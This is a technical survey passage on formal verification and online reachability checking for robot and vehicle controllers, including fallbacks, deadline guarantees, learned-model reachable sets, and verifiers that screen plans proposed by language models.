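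Andrew Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about systems of symbols. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a prover could use, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behavior over short periods.

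The objection is much stronger for some uses of AI than for others. Silva and Silvestre could bound their model's error because a spacecraft near a docking point has six state variables and follows well-understood laws. No comparable model exists of how a society would respond to an AI system's advice.

Supporters can reply that a proof makes its assumptions explicit, so others can examine them, and that a deliberately pessimistic model can be useful without being accurate. But such a model must still allow for whatever the real world does, and Huang and colleagues proved that data alone can't show that it does, even for a simple plan. Better automated provers would make the proofs easier to produce but wouldn't remove this difficulty.

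The approach is still mainly a research program. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents learn and verify a world model at the same time, updating their estimates of its error as they collect data. In one example, a delivery robot finds a shortcut it has rarely visited. The model predicts the route is safe, but forklifts use it, so the verifier should mark it as uncertified until the robot has more data.

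Delgrange writes that current estimates of this kind of error are conservative and often assume that the data distribution never changes or that the agent has already explored every state. Existing methods for verification during learning need an accurate model of the safety-relevant parts of the environment, need fully known dynamics, or don't scale to large problems.

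## Checking reachability while the controller runs

Engineers can leave much of the verification until the controller is running. In *online verification*, the controller computes reachable sets for each new plan and carries out only the plans that pass this check. The planner can then be a random search or a neural network too large to analyze.

### The loop

At each planning step:

1. The planner proposes a plan, which may be a list of actions or a trajectory with a feedback rule for following it.
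2. The verifier encloses every state the plan could lead to from the current state, for all allowed disturbances.
3. It checks that these sets avoid all obstacles until one of them lies inside the goal, and that this happens before time runs out.
4. If the plan passes, the controller begins to carry it out. If not, it continues with the last plan that passed.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, notes that a verifier's verdict covers only the plans it analyzed. In the one-dimensional example with ε = 0.1, a plan of five moves of −1 passes when it starts from 5 but fails when it starts from 4.2.

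The last plan that passed remains valid because the real state is always in one of the sets the verifier has already computed. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) uses this argument for cars whose view is partly blocked. If the car has a safe fallback at the start and its reachable sets are exact or overestimated, it has a safe fallback at every later step.

### Keeping the original deadline

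Even if every plan passes, the controller may never arrive, like the agent that plans "wait, wait, go" at every step. The check therefore has to use the time that remains. At step k, a new plan passes only if it arrives within T − k steps. With T = 3, this happens:

| Step | Proposed plan | Steps left | Result | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | wait, wait, go | 3 | Passes | wait |
| 1 | wait, wait, go | 2 | Fails | wait, from the old plan |
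| 2 | wait, wait, go | 1 | Fails | go, from the old plan |

The agent arrives at step 3, with no change to its planner or its reward.

Checking reachability at run time guarantees arrival from every state in the start set X0 only if a proof done in advance shows that the controller has a verified first plan from each of them. Any time the controller spends computing that plan after the clock starts counts towards the deadline. The fallback must also reach the goal in the time that remains, since stopping somewhere safe short of the goal doesn't meet the deadline.

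### Fallbacks that only stop

Online verification for vehicles usually aims at safety, and the fallback is to brake. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) notes that researchers had already shown online verification was feasible for lane changes on a real Cadillac SRX.

Robot arms can use the same idea. In *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design* (2020), every plan includes a braking maneuver, with enough time between the planning time limit and the end of the plan for the arm to stop from its maximum speed. If the planner doesn't find a new plan in time, the arm continues the old one and brakes. After braking, the mobile robot in *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) stays stopped until it finds a new input, which could take any amount of time.

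In *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), a language model proposes driving actions, such as staying in the lane while braking, in order of preference. A verifier checks them in that order and accepts the first that passes. If none passes, or the language model replies too late, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

For each proposed action, the verifier computes the states the car could reach while obeying the traffic rules and avoiding the predicted positions of other road users. The action passes if this set never becomes empty. An empty set proves that no suitable trajectory exists, but because the set is an over-approximation, it can be nonempty even when there is none. The car therefore still needs a trajectory planner to look for a trajectory, and a fail-safe in case the planner can't find one. The guarantee also depends on the predictions about other road users.

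A deadline can allow for some stops. In the one-dimensional example with ε = 0.1, each full move makes at least 0.9 of progress, and a stopped system can drift back by 0.1 per step. A run from 5 with s stopped steps is certain to arrive on time if

**s ≤ 0.9T − 4.5.**

A deadline of 5 allows no stops, a deadline of 7 allows one, and a deadline of 10 allows four. If the number of stops is unlimited, the controller cannot be guaranteed to meet any deadline.

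In *CSymPlan*, Narendra, Saini and colleagues (2026) verify that a robot arm both stays safe and reaches its target. They divide the possible positions and velocities of the arm's tip into cells. For each request, their program works backward from the target to find the cells from which the arm is guaranteed to arrive within H steps, then returns actions that keep it on course. Before using a stored action, the controller checks that the arm is still close to the state for which the program computed it.

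The guarantee holds separately for each request. If every new request allows another H steps, the deadline keeps getting later, so proving that the original deadline is met would require reducing H to the number of steps that remain. When no certified action exists, the arm holds its position and may send a new request with a larger target, but reaching that target doesn't prove that the arm reached G.

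Narendra and colleagues count safe stops and timeouts separately from successes, and don't claim that every online task succeeds. They also report a "safe-resolution rate", which combines successes with safe stops and timeouts. An arm that never moved could score 100% on this rate if the obstacles stayed still, so the success rate is the relevant measure of whether the arm reaches its goal.

The offline version computes a complete policy in advance, which took 290 seconds in simulation. This policy reached the goal in every simulated trial, while a planner that samples action sequences succeeded in 95%. But a change to the goal or the obstacles invalidates the policy. Both versions certify only the position of the arm's tip, so another part of the arm could still hit something.

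### A fallback that reaches the goal

Schürmann, Kochdumper and Althoff, in *Reachset Model Predictive Control for Disturbed Nonlinear Systems*, use a fallback that arrives. Their controller also accounts for disturbances, measurement noise and its own computing time. In each cycle, it does the following:

1. It measures the state. Because of noise, this gives a set of possible states, which it narrows using the set it had predicted.
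2. It reserves a fixed time for computing. The old plan continues during this time, so the controller works out where the system could be at the end of it, and plans from there.
3. It optimizes a single trajectory from the center of that set. It tightens the constraints using a guess, based on the old plan, of how large the new reachable sets will be.
4. It computes the actual reachable sets for a feedback controller that follows the trajectory, and checks them against the limits on states and actions. The final set must lie inside a *terminal region*, from which another controller is known to reach the goal.
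5. If the plan passes in time, the controller switches to it. Otherwise it finishes the old plan and then uses the terminal region's controller.

A bad guess in step 3 may waste a cycle, but it can't make the guarantee false, because step 4 computes the sets again. Computing reachable sets only for the finished trajectory, instead of for every trajectory the optimizer considers, also saves time.

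Recursive feasibility alone wouldn't ensure arrival, so each new plan must also make progress. Schürmann and colleagues define a set's distance as the fraction by which a slightly shrunken terminal region must grow to contain it. They add up the distances along the plan, and require each new total to be lower than the last by more than a fixed amount α. The rest of the old plan always meets this condition, because dropping its first set removes a distance greater than α. The system therefore enters the terminal region within

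**(total distance along the first plan) / α steps.**

This is similar to Richards and How's falling cost, but it works for nonlinear systems.

The bound can be very loose. In a test on a simulated chemical reactor, α was 0.1 and the first plan covered 11 steps of 1.8 seconds. If the ten distances along that plan averaged 2, the bound would be 200 steps, or six minutes, even though the plan takes less than 20 seconds. The controller could guarantee a deadline of 11 steps by accepting only plans that enter the terminal region no later than the previous plan would.

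The theorem guarantees that the system then reaches the goal in finite time, but gives no upper limit on that time. A complete proof would also have to account for the longest time the last controller can take.

The reactor has two state variables, and planning and verification took at most 0.51 of the 0.54 seconds allowed. The margin is narrow, but the guarantee would still hold if a result came late, because the old plan also leads to the goal.

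### Fast reachable sets for learned models

The reactor's equations are known, but with a learned model the verifier has to propagate sets through a neural network. A planner that samples action sequences may need this computation for hundreds of candidate sequences. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) does it on a graphics processor (GPU).

They use simplified Taylor models, each a linear formula plus an error interval, sometimes with a few quadratic terms. The number of terms is fixed for a given number of state variables, so the GPU can process many sets at once. For neural networks, they use CROWN's linear bounds but give the upper and lower bounds the same slope. The result is a linear formula plus an interval, which the next step can use directly. Earlier tools that combined the two methods typically converted the set to intervals when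 passing it from one method to the other, which lost the dependence between variables.

For a network with three layers of 96 neurons, this was about 100 times as fast as a CROWN baseline over ten steps. The baseline's sets were slightly smaller because it tracks dependence across time steps.

The method also handled a simulated swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables. Computing the reachable sets for 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, took 0.198 seconds, compared with 0.140 seconds for a single quadrotor. In the position variables, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times as large as those from 100,000 simulated runs. Simulations can miss reachable states, so the computed sets may be closer to the true ones than this ratio suggests.

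Longer runs are harder. The table gives the median size of the computed sets for a quadrotor, relative to the sets found by sampling:

| Length of run | Learned dynamics model | Neural controller | Neural controller, start set split in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 times as long | 1.9 | 18.6 | 6.2 |

These medians leave out runs whose computed sets became infinitely large. For the neural controller, that happened in 42% of cases without splitting and 24% with it. An infinite set can't fit inside a goal, so a check for arrival would fail in those cases even if the controller always reached the goal.

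Shen and Chou also train models to be easier to verify. Their training minimizes the usual prediction error plus a penalty that grows with the total width of the reachable sets. It begins with one-step predictions and a large start set, then gradually lengthens the predictions and shrinks the start set. The resulting models were almost as accurate as ordinary ones and had much smaller reachable sets. But a model can have small reachable sets and still be wrong. A model that always predicted the same next state would have the smallest sets possible, so engineers still have to bound the trained model's error.

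### A penalty is not a check

Shen and Chou use the reachable sets in an MPC planner that samples action sequences. It scores each sequence by

**predicted task cost + C × (amount by which the reachable sets violate the constraints).**

The planner can choose a plan that violates the constraints. Suppose C is 50, one plan has a task cost of 10 and no violation, and another has a task cost of 2 and a violation of 0.1. The first plan's score is 10 and the second's is 2 + 50 × 0.1 = 7, so the planner chooses the second. To provide a guarantee, the controller would have to reject every plan with a violation, keep a verified fallback, and require the plan to reach the goal in the time remaining.

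The paper acknowledges that "guarantees are with respect to the learned dynamics", and suggests adding a calibrated error bound, such as one from conformal prediction. The planner's reachable sets allow for uncertainty in the current state, but not for a new disturbance at every later step. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the planner knows the starting position, 5, to within 0.1. Five moves of −1 appear to end in [−0.1, 0.1]. If each move also adds a disturbance of up to 0.1, the true range is [−0.6, 0.6], which extends outside the goal.

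The quadrotor test also does not prove arrival because the planner's model includes only the three position coordinates, while a separate neural controller follows the plan using the full 12-variable dynamics. A proof would have to bound how far the quadrotor can stray from the plan and enlarge the planner's sets by that distance.

The penalty helped in simulation. The tasks were to push a T-shaped block around a forbidden region and to fly a quadrotor past a spherical obstacle. The planner performed about as well as an ordinary one when disturbances were small or absent, and succeeded more often when they were larger. Under the larger disturbances, an ordinary planner with an ordinarily trained model did much worse, especially on the quadrotor task. In one failure, the ordinary planner placed the pusher too close to the block, and an accidental contact knocked the block too far off course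 to recover.

On a real robot arm, the planner ran about 10 times a second, or 5 with an extra step to shrink the reachable sets. That is fast enough for real use, but the hardware test was a demonstration and didn't measure a success rate.

### When the check is slow or too conservative

Some checks are too slow to run online. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) verifies plans from large neural networks by having a small neural controller follow them. For a quadcopter with 12 state variables, computing the reachable sets for one five-second plan took 2,153 seconds.

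They therefore build a library of verified plans in advance. Each plan's final reachable set lies inside the goal, so the robot is guaranteed to arrive by a known step. When the robot is about to move, the large planner proposes a plan and the controller follows the most similar one in the library. In one test, a vision-language model proposed plans for a wheeled robot. Following its plans without verification was safe in only 16% of 50 trials, while the library's plans were certified safe from the same start set.

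The library can also cover a large start set, with a verified plan for each cell. If the obstacles change, the controller can check the stored sets against the new obstacles in about 0.12 seconds. But some cells may then have no safe plan, so the guarantee no longer covers starts in them.

Slow checks can make a run miss its deadline. In *Real-Time Sampling-Based Safe Motion Planning for Robotic Manipulators in Dynamic Environments* (2025), about 2.9% of a robot arm's runs failed because they exceeded the time limit. The safe version of the planner also moved the arm more slowly and succeeded less often. In the one-dimensional example with ε = 0.1, suppose each check has an independent 10% chance of being late, and the system stops for one step each time. A deadline of 8 allows two stops, so a run from 5 meets it with a probability of at least 96%. A deadline of 5 allows no stops, and the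 guaranteed probability falls to 59%.

A check that is too conservative can keep the system from starting. Suppose ε is 0.15 and the planner proposes fixed lists of actions. The reachable set grows by 0.3 at every step, so after four steps it is 1.2 wide, too wide to fit inside the goal, which is 1 wide. No list can bring the system from 5 to the goal within three steps, so every plan fails the check, whatever the deadline. A controller that waits for a plan to pass would stay where it is, although the ordinary replanning controller always reaches the goal by step 6.

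Verifying each plan together with a feedback rule, like the one in Richards and How's method, solves this problem. The reachable set is then never more than 0.3 wide, and a six-step plan starting from 5 passes verification.
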